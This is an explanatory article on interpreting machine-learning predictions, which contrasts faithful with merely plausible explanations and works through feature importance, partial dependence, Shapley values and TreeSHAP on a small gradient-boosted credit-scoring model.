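# Can Machines Explain Their Predictions? Interpreting Gradient-Boosted Models and Neural Networks in Human Terms

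## The difference between an output and a reason

Explainable artificial intelligence is the branch of computer science that tries to give people understandable reasons for the results of AI systems. These systems are usually trained models, which are mathematical functions whose internal numbers a computer has adjusted to fit a large set of past cases. Banks, hospitals, courts and employers consult such models about loans, diagnoses, bail and job candidates. The two most important kinds here are gradient-boosted models and neural networks. A gradient-boosted model adds up the results of many small decision trees and is the usual choice for tables of data such as credit records. A neural network passes its input through layers of simple numerical operations; the language models behind chatbots are neural networks. Both kinds can contain far more steps than a person could follow, so they are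 often called "black boxes". An earlier wave of research dealt with expert systems, which are programs made of hand-written rules. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a review of what the social sciences know about explanation, the computer scientist Tim Miller (2017) describes the present wave as a resurgence driven by ethical concerns and users' lack of trust.

### Five answers to one question

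A woman applies for a loan, and the lender enters her details into a model that estimates the probability of default. The estimate is above the lender's cut-off, so the lender turns her down, and she asks why.

The lender could answer by giving the arithmetic, including every threshold in every tree, the running total, and the conversion to a probability. This would be complete and true, but almost nobody could use it. In an article summarized in *Against Interpretability* (Pedeferri, 2021), the philosopher Maya Krishnan compares this to a person who, when asked for the reason behind an answer, describes how their neurons are firing.

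The lender could give a shorter answer by naming the features that mattered. A feature is one input to the model, such as income, the number of missed payments, or credit utilisation (the share of her available credit that she has used). For example, the lender might tell her that high utilisation raised her estimate. Or it could tell her what would have changed the result, such as that her estimate would have fallen under the cut-off if her utilisation had been below some level.

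Those last two answers can differ, even though they sound alike. In an invented model, risk depends on utilisation alone, is lowest at 30 per cent, and is the same at 0 and 60 per cent. If an applicant at 60 per cent is compared with someone at 0, utilisation appears to have contributed nothing, because their estimates are equal. Yet halving her utilisation would lower her estimate. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) shows that the problem is general. Feature attribution means giving each feature a number for its share in a prediction. Many attribution methods meet two requirements: the shares add up to the gap between the prediction and some reference prediction, and the shares for a sum of two models are the sums of the shares for each. With any such method, a user who wants to know which change would help cannot in general do better than random guessing. Plain linear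 models are an exception, but most models of interest are more complex. In a linear model, each share is a fixed coefficient multiplied by the feature's distance from the reference, and the sign of the coefficient determines which way to change the feature.

Two more answers lie outside the model. The first explains why people with high utilisation default more often than others, which an economist might know. The second addresses whether the lender was right to refuse her, given the law, the cut-off it chose and the data it used. Miller separates this second kind of answer, a justification, from an explanation, because a justification shows why a decision is good and need not describe how anyone reached it. A lender may have excellent grounds for a refusal even if those grounds played no part in the computation, and an accurate description of the computation may show that a refusal was indefensible.

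The output alone doesn't answer these questions. Two models can give the same woman the same probability, one because of her utilisation and the other because of her missed payments, so nobody can infer the reason from the number. *Reasons, Values, Stakeholders* (2021) uses a similar case, in which an algorithm rejects a competent job candidate named Nora. It argues that she wants an explanation grounded in fact, not just a story that makes the rejection feel intelligible. The paper sorts explanatory questions into five clusters and says that most design work on explainable systems has dealt with only two of them, mainly by pointing to input features in single cases.

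### Interpretable models and explanations after the fact

A lender can give a reason for a prediction in two broad ways. It can use an interpretable model, whose form a person can read and follow to the prediction, such as a short scorecard that adds points for each missed payment. Or it can keep a complex model and compute a post-hoc explanation after training. *Explainable AI as evidence of fair decisions* contrasts two credit-scoring products: the FICO model, from which an analyst can derive explanations directly, and CreditOptics, a neural network that needs an additional method to explain it.

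Whether a model is interpretable depends on its size as well as its type. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) proposes a strict test, which a model passes if a person could take its inputs and parameters and step through every calculation in reasonable time. A linear model with thousands of inputs fails. Decision trees are less clear-cut, because each prediction follows only one path of yes-or-no questions. A person may be able to trace that path in a minute even when the whole tree is far too large to take in. By this standard, a compact neural network could count as more transparent than a very deep tree or a linear model with very many inputs.

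Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues against post-hoc explanations. An explanation that matched the black box everywhere would make the black box unnecessary, so in her view any post-hoc explanation must be wrong somewhere. The argument is strong against explanations that stand in for a whole model, but weaker against explanations of single predictions. "With utilisation of 25 per cent you would have passed" can be exactly true of a model without reproducing it. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, treat a model's built-in interpretability as a claim that someone has to verify. They cite attention, a mechanism by which neural networks weight parts of a text. Researchers had taken the weights as a ready-made explanation until later experiments cast doubt on that interpretation.

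Explanations can also be local, covering one prediction, or global, covering the model's behaviour over many cases. Missed payments may matter most across a lender's whole portfolio, but that may be irrelevant to an applicant who has never missed one. A local explanation may also not apply to other cases, even very similar ones. Lipton warns that a saliency map, which highlights the parts of an image to which a network's output is most sensitive, can look very different after a change to a single pixel.

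### Faithful and plausible

An explanation is faithful if it accurately represents how the model behaved, and plausible if people find it convincing. Jacovi and Goldberg complain that researchers often confuse the two, and a hypothetical case shows the problems this can cause.

Suppose the lender's model relies mostly on postcode, though nobody on the staff has noticed. To write its refusal letters, the lender trains a second program on letters that loan officers wrote in earlier years. Those officers usually cited debt, so the program produces a fluent paragraph about debts too large for the applicant's income. Her debts are large, and she believes the letter, as would most bank managers. But if someone halved the debt in a copy of her file and ran the model again, the estimate would not change. She spends a year paying off what she owes, reapplies, and gets the same refusal.

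Nothing in the letter's wording could have warned her. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement should not be used to evaluate faithfulness, because people who could judge it by reading an explanation would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. The evidence has to come from the model, and researchers have devised several measures for collecting it. An explanation's usefulness is also weak evidence that it is faithful. In a thought experiment by Jacovi and Goldberg, an explanation system highlights random meaningful words when a model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon make better decisions with its help, although none of the highlights show what drove the prediction.

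An explanation can match a model's outputs and still misdescribe how the model computed them. Rudin considers models that predict rearrest from age and criminal history, both of which correlate with race in the data she has worked with. A second model that used race directly might reproduce most of the predictions, but its explanation ("because they are black") would be wrong, since the original models don't use race. She thinks the news organisation ProPublica made roughly this error when it fitted a linear model to the scores of COMPAS, a proprietary tool used in American courts, and accused the tool of depending on race. Because the workings of COMPAS are secret, her alternative, that the scores depend on factors such as age and criminal history instead, is only a possibility.

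Jacovi and Goldberg propose judging explanations by their degree of faithfulness, and do not expect any method to be perfectly faithful. An explanation should be faithful enough, for a given model or region of inputs, to be useful in practice. They argue that a plausible explanation that isn't faithful enough may be the worst case when a judge relies on it to decide about someone's liberty.

### What people expect from an explanation

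Before asking machines to give people reasons, it helps to know what people count as a reason. Miller surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science and found that explanations between people are contrastive. Someone who asks why P happened wants to know why it happened instead of Q, the "foil" they had expected. The foil is often unstated, but which answer is good depends on it. "Because she was hot" explains why Elizabeth opened the door instead of leaving it shut, but not why she opened it instead of switching on the air conditioning, since the heat explains both equally well.

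The refused applicant may have any of several foils in mind. She may be asking why the lender refused her instead of approving her, why it refused her but approved her neighbour, or why it refused her now after approving her last year. Miller takes these three types of contrast (between outcomes, between individuals and between times) from the philosophers Van Bouwel and Weber, who deny that every why-question has an implicit foil, since some people just want to know how a fact came about. A contrast makes explaining easier because the explainer only needs to mention the differences between the two cases. If the applicant and her neighbour have the same income, the explanation can leave out income.

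People also rarely want the full set of causes. They select one or two, with known biases. Finally, explanation is social. The explainer fits the answer to what the listener already seems to believe, and the listener can ask another question. For that reason, Miller does not consider a bare display of causes, which is what much technical work produces, to be an explanation. He adds that probabilities persuade people less than causes do, which is a problem for models that output probabilities.

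Some of this rests on experiments. In one that Miller describes, participants watched two balls collide while an eye tracker recorded their gaze. When asked what would have happened without the collision, they looked along the path the ball would have taken, so they were evidently simulating the alternative. Most of the evidence, though, concerns how people explain things to each other. Applying it to software depends on the further claim that users have the same expectations of machines.

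The social view also carries a risk. Miller allows that when the goal is to win trust, a less likely but more convincing explanation may sometimes serve the explainer better, as in the letter about debt. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) takes a harder line, arguing that plausibility is an incentive of the explainer and that building systems to pursue it is an ethical issue. For a refused borrower, the harder line seems right. The lender can use selection and contrast to choose which true things to tell her, but not to justify telling her something false.

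### Several aims under one word

Lipton reviewed researchers' reasons for wanting interpretable models and found that "interpretability" referred to several different goals. Some researchers wanted grounds for trust. Others wanted to find causes in data, to know whether a model would still work once conditions changed, to give a human decision-maker more information, or to check that decisions were fair. A method that serves one of these goals may not help with another. For example, a list of similar past borrowers could help a loan officer think about a case but reveal nothing about discrimination. Lipton argues persuasively that people ask for interpretations when the quantity the computer optimised, usually predictive accuracy, leaves out something they care about. *Deep learning interpretability in neuroimaging*, a recent survey, still reports no formal definition of either interpretability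 or explainability.

Krishnan is more sceptical. According to Pedeferri's summary, she holds that the terms are unclear and that people really value fairness, privacy or reliability, with interpretability as one possible means. On this view, people should pursue those ends with whatever tools work. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a review of research into the inner workings of neural networks, quotes her criticism that the field is "characterizing one possible solution as the problem itself". To check fairness, for example, one can compare a lender's approval and default rates across two groups of applicants without examining the model's inner workings.

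Defenders have a partial reply. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017) concedes that fields with formal criteria, such as privacy, have flourished without interpretability, and reserves it for qualitative checks on what nobody has yet formalised. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) grants that metrics can deal with some kinds of discrimination, but says safety still calls for some qualitative judgement because no test reproduces all the conditions a model will run in. The 2025 review admitted that interpretability methods did not then outperform black-box baselines, and defended them partly because they might improve.

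Krishnan's argument is strongest for developers and regulators, for whom an explanation is one tool among others, and much weaker for the woman with the refusal letter. She can't learn why the lender refused her from a statistic showing that it is fair on average. If she is owed a reason, as the law in some places holds, other evidence can't substitute for it. Krishnan does not claim to have made a decisive case for abandoning the concept.

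### The model and the world

A feature can affect a score without causing the default that the score predicts. Lipton notes that credit scores have used the ratio of a person's debt to their available credit, and that a borrower can improve this ratio by asking for a higher credit limit while spending as before. This changes her score but not her ability to repay. The explanation "Your debt ratio lowered your score" can therefore describe the model correctly and still be a poor guide to the borrower's finances.

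In medicine, the same confusion could kill patients. Lipton recounts a model, described by Caruana and colleagues, that predicted death from pneumonia and assigned lower risk to patients who also had asthma. The pattern in the data was real, because asthmatic patients had received more aggressive treatment and so had survived more often. A hospital that used the model to decide who needed urgent care would have withdrawn the treatment that kept more asthmatic patients alive. A faithful explanation is valuable here because it shows doctors that the model relies on a rule they should not follow.

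Whether an explanation should describe the model or the data depends on its purpose. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) showed this by comparing two attribution methods. The first credits only features that the model uses, while the second also spreads credit over correlated features. Using LendingClub loan data, the researchers ranked each applicant's features by each method and reset them to the average one by one. The estimated risk fell far faster with the first method's ranking. They then simulated patients' response to a drug as a sum of the activity of 40 genes out of 1,000, and the second method's ranking recovered more of the 40. The first method therefore suits a borrower, who has to deal with a particular model, while the second suits a biologist, who has little interest in any one model and wants to find every gene worth testing. However,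 the loan experiment measures only changes in the score, and a real applicant could not make some of the changes it tests, such as setting her age to the average.

Spreading credit over correlated features still does not establish causes. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that most attribution methods measure association, and that interpreting their results causally requires assumptions about how the data arose that are rarely stated and rarely hold.

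### Who is asking

The value of an explanation depends on who is asking, because different people have different questions. *Interpretable to Whom?* (2018) distinguishes between the people who create a system, those who operate it, those who use it to make decisions, those affected by the decisions, and those who examine the system. For the loan, most of the relevant questions come from four of these groups.

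| Who asks | Typical question | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Does the model refuse people like her because of a fault in the data? | A global view, with detail on odd cases |
| Professional user, such as a loan officer | Should I follow this estimate? | What the estimate includes and what it leaves out |
| Auditor | Do the lender's stated reasons match the model, and does it treat groups alike? | Access to the model, and faithful explanations over many cases |
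| Affected person | Why did the lender refuse me, and what can I do about it? | A short, faithful answer about her own case that she can contest or act on |

For a professional user, what a score leaves out can matter more than what it includes. Rudin reports that COMPAS scores do not account for the seriousness of the current crime, so judges must combine the two themselves; she suspects that many judges do not know this. An auditor's needs depend on their access to the model. *ExplainerPFN* (2026) presents a method for estimating attributions from inputs and predictions alone, for outsiders who cannot query the model, and acknowledges that explanations made this way can only be true to the data.

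The applicant's interests also conflict with the lender's. She most wants an exact list of changes that would raise her score. But if enough borrowers act on such a list by requesting higher limits and opening spare accounts, the score may stop predicting who will repay, so the lender has a reason to keep the list vague.

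## How a gradient-boosted model reaches a score

A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about a case. The first question is called the root, and each answer leads either to another question or to a leaf, which holds the number the tree outputs. With loan records, each question compares one feature with a threshold, as in "Is utilisation above 50 per cent?" To build a tree, a computer tries many features and thresholds at the root and keeps the split that most reduces the error on past cases. It then does the same inside each branch until the tree reaches a size limit.

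A single small tree can be read as an explanation of its own predictions. *Decision trees*, an article on this family of models, points out that the route to a leaf is a rule linking the result to the conditions the case met. But a small tree's estimates are crude. A tree with eight leaves can give only eight different estimates, and two borrowers just either side of a threshold may get very different ones. Boosting addresses this by adding up the outputs of many small trees.

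### Building the sum

The simplest kind of boosting predicts a quantity, such as the amount of money a borrower will fail to repay. Jiang, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *qshap*, write it as a short recursion. The first prediction is the average outcome, which is the same for everyone. Subtracting it from each actual outcome leaves an error, or residual, for every past case. The computer fits a small tree to these residuals, multiplies the tree's output by a fraction (the learning rate), and adds the result to the earlier prediction:

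new prediction = old prediction + learning rate × output of the new tree

Training then computes the new residuals and fits the next tree to them. After several hundred rounds, the model is the sum of the starting constant and all the shrunken trees.

Default is a yes-or-no outcome, so a credit model adds up log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of default. A value of 0 means a probability of 50 per cent, and negative values mean less. The usual measure of error, or loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. The gradient is the rate at which the loss changes as the log-odds rise. For one borrower it equals p − y, where y is 1 if she defaulted and 0 if she repaid. The computer fits each new tree to the negative of the gradient, y − p, which is a residual. If the model estimated a 20 per cent chance of default, the residual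 is 0.8 for a borrower who defaulted and −0.2 for one who repaid.

Suppose a leaf contains 100 borrowers, all with current estimates of 20 per cent, and 36 of them defaulted. Their residuals add up to 36 × 0.8 − 64 × 0.2 = 16. *Individualized and Global Feature Attributions for Gradient Boosted Trees* describes a training procedure that also uses the hessian, which measures how fast the gradient changes. For this loss, the hessian is p(1 − p) per borrower, which adds up to 100 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 16 for the leaf. The leaf's value is the sum of the residuals divided by the sum of the hessians, which is 1.0. (The XGBoost package by default adds a penalty of 1 to the divisor, which would make the value 0.94.) With a learning rate of 0.1, the model adds 0.1 to these borrowers' log-odds, and their estimate rises from 20 to about 21.6 per cent. Later trees can move the estimate closer to 36 per cent,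 and small steps limit the harm that any one tree does by fitting a chance pattern.

### A credit model with two trees

A lender's model with two yes-or-no features is small enough to work through by hand. M is 1 if the applicant has missed a payment, and U is 1 if her utilisation is high. The constant is −2.0 in log-odds, which corresponds to a probability of about 12 per cent.

Tree 1 splits first on missed payments and adds 1.2 if M = 1. If M = 0, it adds 0.6 when U = 1 and subtracts 0.4 when U = 0. Tree 2 splits first on utilisation and subtracts 0.3 if U = 0. If U = 1, it adds 0.8 when M = 1 and 0.2 when M = 0. These values already include the learning rate.

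| Missed payment (M) | High utilisation (U) | Share of applicants | Constant + tree 1 + tree 2 | Log-odds | Probability of default |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 60% | −2.0 − 0.4 − 0.3 | −2.7 | 6% |
| 0 | 1 | 20% | −2.0 + 0.6 + 0.2 | −1.2 | 23% |
| 1 | 0 | 5% | −2.0 + 1.2 − 0.3 | −1.1 | 25% |
| 1 | 1 | 15% | −2.0 + 1.2 + 0.8 | 0.0 | 50% |

The lender refuses anyone whose log-odds are above −1.0 (a probability of about 27 per cent), so it refuses only applicants with both problems. The two features are correlated. Of the applicants who have missed a payment, 75 per cent also have high utilisation, compared with 25 per cent of the others.

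### Why many readable trees make an unreadable model

The table can fully replace both trees only because there are two features. Each additional yes-or-no feature doubles the number of rows. In *Explainable AI for Trees*, Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) trained a boosted model to predict deaths among 14,407 people from 79 features. It had 6,765 trees, each up to four questions deep. Anyone could read one tree in a minute, but a single prediction can involve about 27,000 comparisons. Even if all 79 features were yes-or-no, a full table would need 2^79 rows, or roughly 600 billion trillion.

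Reading a few of the trees doesn't help much either, because each tree corrects the sum of those before it. In the credit model, an applicant with a missed payment and low utilisation gets −0.3 from tree 2. She would look like a safe borrower from that number alone, but her total is far above that of someone with neither a missed payment nor high utilisation.

Lundberg and colleagues argue that boosted trees can be more interpretable than linear models. They simulated a yes-or-no outcome that depended only on age and body mass index, and made the relationship gradually less linear. Even moderate curvature led the linear model to give weight to irrelevant features, while the boosted model's explanations stayed closer to the two relevant ones. This is a good reason to distrust the coefficients of a linear model that fits badly. But the simulation tested what explanations recover from the data,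 and the boosted model's explanations had to be calculated separately because nobody can extract them by reading thousands of trees.

### Boosted trees and neural models for tables

Boosted trees were for many years the standard choice for tabular data, and their advantage over neural networks was one reason to accept that they are hard to interpret. That advantage has since shrunk. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) compared 16 models on 51 datasets chosen by hand from 1,053. Boosted trees were still strong, but the best neural networks equalled or beat them once the networks' settings were tuned and several versions of each were combined. On small tables, the leaders were tabular foundation models such as TabPFN, a neural network from the company Prior Labs that is trained in advance, largely on artificial tables. TabPFN takes a new table's past cases as part of its input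 and predicts the outcomes of further cases without separate training.

*TabArena* covered only tasks in which a random sample of the data is a fair test. A lender faces a harder task because it trains on old loans and scores future applicants. *Beyond IID* (2026) extended the comparison to 142 datasets, including some whose test cases came later than the training cases or from groups absent from training, such as a new hospital. Foundation models clearly won on half of the datasets, and at least one of them matched the best conventional model on another fifth. They clearly lost on 42. After the analysis controlled for other properties of the data, only having more than 100,000 training cases and having test cases from unseen groups significantly predicted a poor ranking for foundation models. Four of the paper's authors are affiliated with Prior Labs, which makes the unfavourable part of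 the result more credible.

In September 2026, Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reported first place on both benchmarks, based on the developer's own figures. The same figures put conventional neural networks ahead of it on large tables, on unseen groups and on later cases, although Prior Labs attributes much of the deficit on later cases to the size of those tables. So boosted trees are not necessarily best even where the foundation models lose. Their position is firmer in lending, where *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) describes boosting as often the strongest machine-learning benchmark, and linear and logistic models as still an important reference for regulators.

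A boosted model can be written out in full as questions and numbers. Replacing it with a neural network such as TabPFN-3.5 would not make scores easier to explain, because each TabPFN-3.5 estimate depends on about 220 million internal numbers and on the past cases the lender supplies with each request. A complete account of an estimate would therefore have to include other borrowers' records.

### Ranking the features

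Analysts who cannot read a boosted model usually begin by ranking its features. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) lists three common ways to do so. The split count is the number of times the trees split on a feature. Gain is the total reduction in training error from those splits. Permutation importance is the rise in the model's error on test cases after the analyst shuffles the feature's values among them, giving each applicant another applicant's value.

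Jiang and colleagues note that these measures capture different things. The first two describe how the trees use a feature, while the third describes how much worse the predictions become without its information. In the credit model, the features tie on split count because each tree splits once on each feature. Sun points out that split counts and gain also favour features with many different values. Income has hundreds of possible thresholds and a yes-or-no feature has only one, so income has many more chances to produce a split that happens to fit noise.

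When two features are correlated, the gain from the information they share goes to whichever feature the tree splits on first. Suppose applicants default at exactly the rates in the table, and a single tree is fitted to their outcomes by squared error. If the tree splits first on missed payments, that feature gets about 73 per cent of the total gain. If it splits first on utilisation, utilisation gets about 68 per cent. Both trees end in the same four leaves and give every applicant the same estimate, but their gains rank the features in opposite orders.

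Permutation importance avoids this dependence on order. On the same assumption about default rates, shuffling either feature raises the credit model's mean squared error from about 0.118 to 0.135, with a slightly larger increase for missed payments. However, shuffling also breaks the link between the features. Applicants with a missed payment and low utilisation make up 5 per cent of the real population but 13 per cent after a shuffle, so the test gives this rare combination too much weight. With stronger correlation, shuffling creates impossible applicants, such as a borrower with no credit cards and a high card balance, and the model's output for them is unreliable. Sun describes this as forcing the model to extrapolate.

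Shuffling one column at a time can understate the importance of near-duplicate features. Suppose a lender records utilisation at the start and end of each month, and the trees use both. Shuffling one column may barely reduce accuracy because the other carries almost the same information. Both columns then rank low, even though the model would do badly without the pair. Shuffling them together would reveal their joint importance, but the analyst has to know which features to group.

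### The fever and cough example

Gain can mislead even when the features are unrelated. *Consistent feature attribution for tree ensembles* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) shows this with two small trees that predict a score from fever and cough. Equal numbers of people have neither symptom, only fever, only cough, or both, and each tree's predictions are exactly right.

The first tree gives 80 to people with both fever and a cough and 0 to everyone else, so the two symptoms matter equally. The second tree is the same except that it adds 10 for anyone with a cough, giving 90 for both symptoms, 10 for a cough alone and 0 otherwise. Cough therefore matters more in the second tree than in the first, and more than fever does. Cough also separates the cases better in the second tree, so that tree splits on cough first, whereas the first tree splits on fever first.

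A feature's gain is the amount its splits reduce the mean squared error. In the first tree, predicting the average of 20 for everyone gives an error of 1,200. The split on fever reduces it to 800, and the splits on cough reduce it to 0, so fever's gain is 400 and cough's is 800. In the second tree, the average is 25 and the starting error is 1,425. The split on cough comes first and reduces the error to 800, and the splits on fever reduce it to 0. Cough's gain has fallen from 800 to 625 although the model now relies on it more, while fever's has doubled although its effect is unchanged. Split counts are misleading in the same way, since cough's count falls from two to one.

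This happens because most of the score appears only when both symptoms are present, so the second question, which completes the combination, gets most of the credit. In the credit population, where the features overlap, the first question had the advantage. Permutation importance handles the example correctly. In the first tree, shuffling either symptom raises the error by 1,600 on average. In the second, shuffling cough raises it by 2,050 and shuffling fever by 1,600.

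Lundberg and his co-authors call measures such as gain inconsistent, because a feature's score can fall when the model comes to depend on it more. Gain accurately records where the error decreased during training, but it is not a reliable way to compare how much a finished model depends on each feature. Many people read the importance charts that software packages produce as if they showed that comparison. Lundberg and his co-authors propose using Shapley values instead, which average a feature's contribution over all the orders in which the features could be added.

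### Plotting a feature's effect

A ranking that places utilisation first also doesn't show whether high utilisation raises or lowers the estimate. A partial dependence plot shows the direction of a feature's effect. For missed payments in the credit model, the computer sets M to 0 for every applicant, leaves U unchanged and averages the log-odds, which gives about −2.18. Setting M to 1 for everyone gives about −0.72, so a missed payment raises the log-odds by about 1.46 on average.

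Comparing real applicants who have missed payments with those who have not would give a difference of 2.05, because the first group also tends to have high utilisation. Partial dependence removes this effect of utilisation, but it has the same drawback as shuffling. It treats 65 per cent of people with missed payments as having low utilisation, when the true figure is 25 per cent.

Accumulated local effects are meant to avoid such unlikely combinations. The analyst divides a numerical feature such as utilisation into narrow bands. For the people whose real values lie in a given band, the computer changes the value from the band's lower edge to its upper edge and averages the change in the model's output. Adding up these averages from band to band gives a curve. Nobody's value moves far from the real one, so the model seldom has to score an impossible combination of values. A yes-or-no feature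 has only one band, which contains everyone, so for missed payments the result is again 1.46.

Correlation can still make the curve misleading, because each band contains different people. Suppose a model adds 0.02 to the log-odds for each point of utilisation if the borrower has missed payments, and nothing otherwise. Suppose also that everyone above 50 per cent utilisation has missed payments and nobody below it has. The accumulated curve is flat up to 50 and then climbs, which looks like a safe limit, although the model has no such limit for anyone. A borrower with missed payments who cut her utilisation from 50 to 20 per cent would still lower her score. The partial dependence plot of the same model is a straight line that is too shallow for borrowers with missed payments and too steep for everyone else.

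### One applicant

Averaging is a problem in the credit model too. A missed payment adds 1.6 to the log-odds of an applicant with low utilisation and 1.2 to those of an applicant with high utilisation, so the average of 1.46 is not correct for any applicant. Lundberg and colleagues found similar variation in their mortality model, where a blood pressure of 180 raised the predicted risk more for younger people than for older ones.

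A global ranking of features is the same for everyone. In the credit model, permutation importance would rank missed payments narrowly first, even for the one applicant in five who has high utilisation but has never missed a payment.

Global scores also combine the size of an effect with how common it is. If a past bankruptcy adds 3.0 to the log-odds of one applicant in a thousand, its average effect across all applicants is 0.003. A feature that moves everyone's log-odds by 0.1 ranks far above it. In the mortality model, Lundberg and colleagues found that some medical measurements with low overall importance greatly affected the predictions for the few people whose results were far out of range. Likewise, the main reason for refusing the bankrupt applicant could be near the bottom of the lender's ranking.

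## Dividing one prediction among its inputs: Shapley values and TreeSHAP

In the credit model, the refused applicant has missed a payment and has high utilisation, which puts her log-odds at 0.0. The average over all applicants is −1.915. A lender could explain her estimate by dividing the gap of 1.915 between her two features, but this has the same problem that made gain misleading, because how much a feature seems to contribute depends on whether it comes first or second.

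### The Shapley formula

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley solved a similar problem in game theory. Several players earn a profit together, some combinations of players earn more than others, and the players want a fair way to split the total. For a prediction, the features take the place of the players and the model's output takes the place of the profit. The share of feature i is

φᵢ = sum over all S of [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

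Here n is the number of features, S is any set of features that leaves out feature i, |S| is the number of features in S, and v(S) is the model's output when only the features in S are known. The exclamation mark means a factorial, so 3! is 3 × 2 × 1.

If the applicant's features are revealed one at a time, the Shapley value of feature i is the average change in the output when i is revealed, taken over all n! possible orders. The fraction in the formula is the proportion of these orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. With two features, each comes first in half of the orders, so both fractions are one half.

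### Why this formula

Lundberg and colleagues justify the choice by three properties that only the Shapley formula has together. The shares must add up to the difference between the prediction and the output with nothing known. A feature that never changes v must get zero. If a change to the model leaves a feature's contribution to every set S the same or larger, that feature's share must not fall. This last property is the consistency that gain lacks.

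The fever and cough trees illustrate consistency. The first tree's average output is 20, and its output for a person with both symptoms is 80. The Shapley values split the difference of 60 equally, giving each symptom 30. The second tree adds 10 to the output when the person has a cough. Cough's Shapley value rises to 35 and fever's stays at 30, whereas gain moved in the wrong direction for both.

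*From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic* (Nadel and Wettenstein, 2025) gives the usual game-theory version, which replaces consistency with two conditions: players who contribute equally get equal shares, and the shares in a sum of two games are the sums of the shares in each. The second condition, linearity, is convenient for boosted models because a computer can work out the shares for each tree separately and add them.

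However, these proofs all assume a given v. A credit model has no output for an applicant whose utilisation is unknown, so someone has to define one, and the formula is unique only once they have. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes this definition as often the most consequential choice in Shapley-based methods. Different ways of filling in the missing features lead to different shares, each the only correct answer for its own v.

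### Computing the shares for trees

Each additional feature doubles the number of sets, so direct calculation is impractical for most real models. Averaging over a sample of the orders is an alternative, but the result is noisy. For a kidney disease model with 333 features, Lundberg and colleagues estimated that low-noise sampling would have taken almost two days of processor time to produce the basic explanations in their study.

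TreeSHAP, the method they proposed instead, computes exact Shapley values for trees. To find v(S), it works down each tree from the root. It follows the applicant's branch at splits on known features. At splits on unknown features, it follows both branches and weights each by the share of training cases that took it. The tree's output is the weighted average of the leaves it reaches.

Applying this rule to one set at a time would still take 2ⁿ passes through each tree. TreeSHAP makes a single pass and tracks all the sets at once. At a split on utilisation, every set that includes utilisation goes entirely down the applicant's branch, while the sets without it divide between the two branches in proportion to the number of training cases in each. In tree 2 of the credit model, the refused applicant reaches the leaf worth 0.8. That leaf receives all of the set containing both features, 43 per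 cent of the set with only utilisation, 35 per cent of the set with only missed payments, and 15 per cent of the empty set.

At each node, TreeSHAP keeps a running total for each size of set instead of storing the sets one by one, because the fraction in the Shapley formula depends on size. At a leaf, it takes each feature on the path in turn and removes it from these totals, to compare the sets with and without that feature. It also removes a feature from the totals when the path splits on that feature a second time. Features that are not on the path cannot affect whether a case reaches the leaf, so TreeSHAP can ignore them there.

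The time TreeSHAP takes to explain one prediction grows as O(TLD²), where T is the number of trees, L is the largest number of leaves in any tree and D is the largest number of questions on any path. The direct method takes O(TLn2ⁿ), where n is the number of features. For the mortality model, with 6,765 trees, 79 features and a depth of four, the first expression is about 1.7 million and the second about 5 × 10³⁰. Neither is an exact count of operations, but the difference is too large for that to affect the comparison.

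### The refused applicant's shares

The credit model has only four sets, so the sums can be done by hand. When no inputs are known, tree 1 sends 20 per cent of the weight to the leaf for missed payments and 80 per cent to the other side, where a quarter of applicants have high utilisation. Its output is 0.2 × 1.2 + 0.8 × (0.25 × 0.6 − 0.75 × 0.4) = 0.12. The same rule gives the other entries.

| Known about the applicant | Tree 1 | Tree 2 | Log-odds, including the constant of −2.0 |
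|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.120 | −0.035 | −1.915 |
| Missed payment (M) | 1.200 | 0.085 | −0.715 |
| High utilisation (U) | 0.720 | 0.457 | −0.823 |
| Both | 1.200 | 0.800 | 0.000 |

If M comes first, it raises the log-odds from −1.915 to −0.715, a change of 1.2. If it comes second, it raises them from −0.823 to 0, a change of 0.823. M's share is the average, 1.01. For U, the two changes are 1.092 and 0.715, so its share is 0.90. The unrounded shares add up to 1.915, the total change in log-odds.

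Tree 1 contributes 0.30 of utilisation's share, even though it gives the applicant 1.2 based on her missed payment alone. This is because v also covers the case where the missed payment is unknown, and in that case high utilisation changes the tree's output.

An older method by the programmer Saabas avoids the oddity by following only the applicant's path and crediting each change in the average output to the feature at that split. It would give M 1.42 and U 0.49. But this amounts to using a single feature order for each tree, so the shares depend on which feature the tree splits on first, and the method is inconsistent in the same way as gain.

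Lundberg and colleagues also compared the two methods with human judgement. They showed 33 Americans four simple "sickness scores" that depended on fever and cough but not headache, and asked them to divide responsibility for the score among the symptoms in three cases per score. Methods based on Shapley values matched the consensus in all twelve cases, while Saabas's method differed clearly in several. This is decent evidence that people find the Shapley division natural when they can see the whole model, but little evidence of how they would interpret the shares when they cannot.

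### A sentence for the applicant

The lender could now write, "Compared with our average applicant, your missed payment and your high credit utilisation both raised the model's estimate of your risk, and the missed payment raised it slightly more." The calculation supports this sentence, but not everything a reader could easily infer from it.

She can't use the shares to predict what would happen if she changed something. Her log-odds are 0, and paying down her cards would lower them to −1.1, the model's output for an applicant with a missed payment and low utilisation. That is below the cut-off of −1.0, so the lender would approve her. But if she subtracted utilisation's share of 0.90 instead, she would get −0.90 and wrongly conclude that paying down her cards wouldn't be enough. The share is smaller than the actual change because it is an average that includes the case where her missed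 payment is unknown, whereas the lender knows about it.

The shares also don't convert into percentage points at a fixed rate. The same 1.01 raises the probability of default by about 16 points when added to the average log-odds, and by about 23 points when added last, bringing the log-odds to 0. A lender that wants to divide up a probability has to do a separate calculation.

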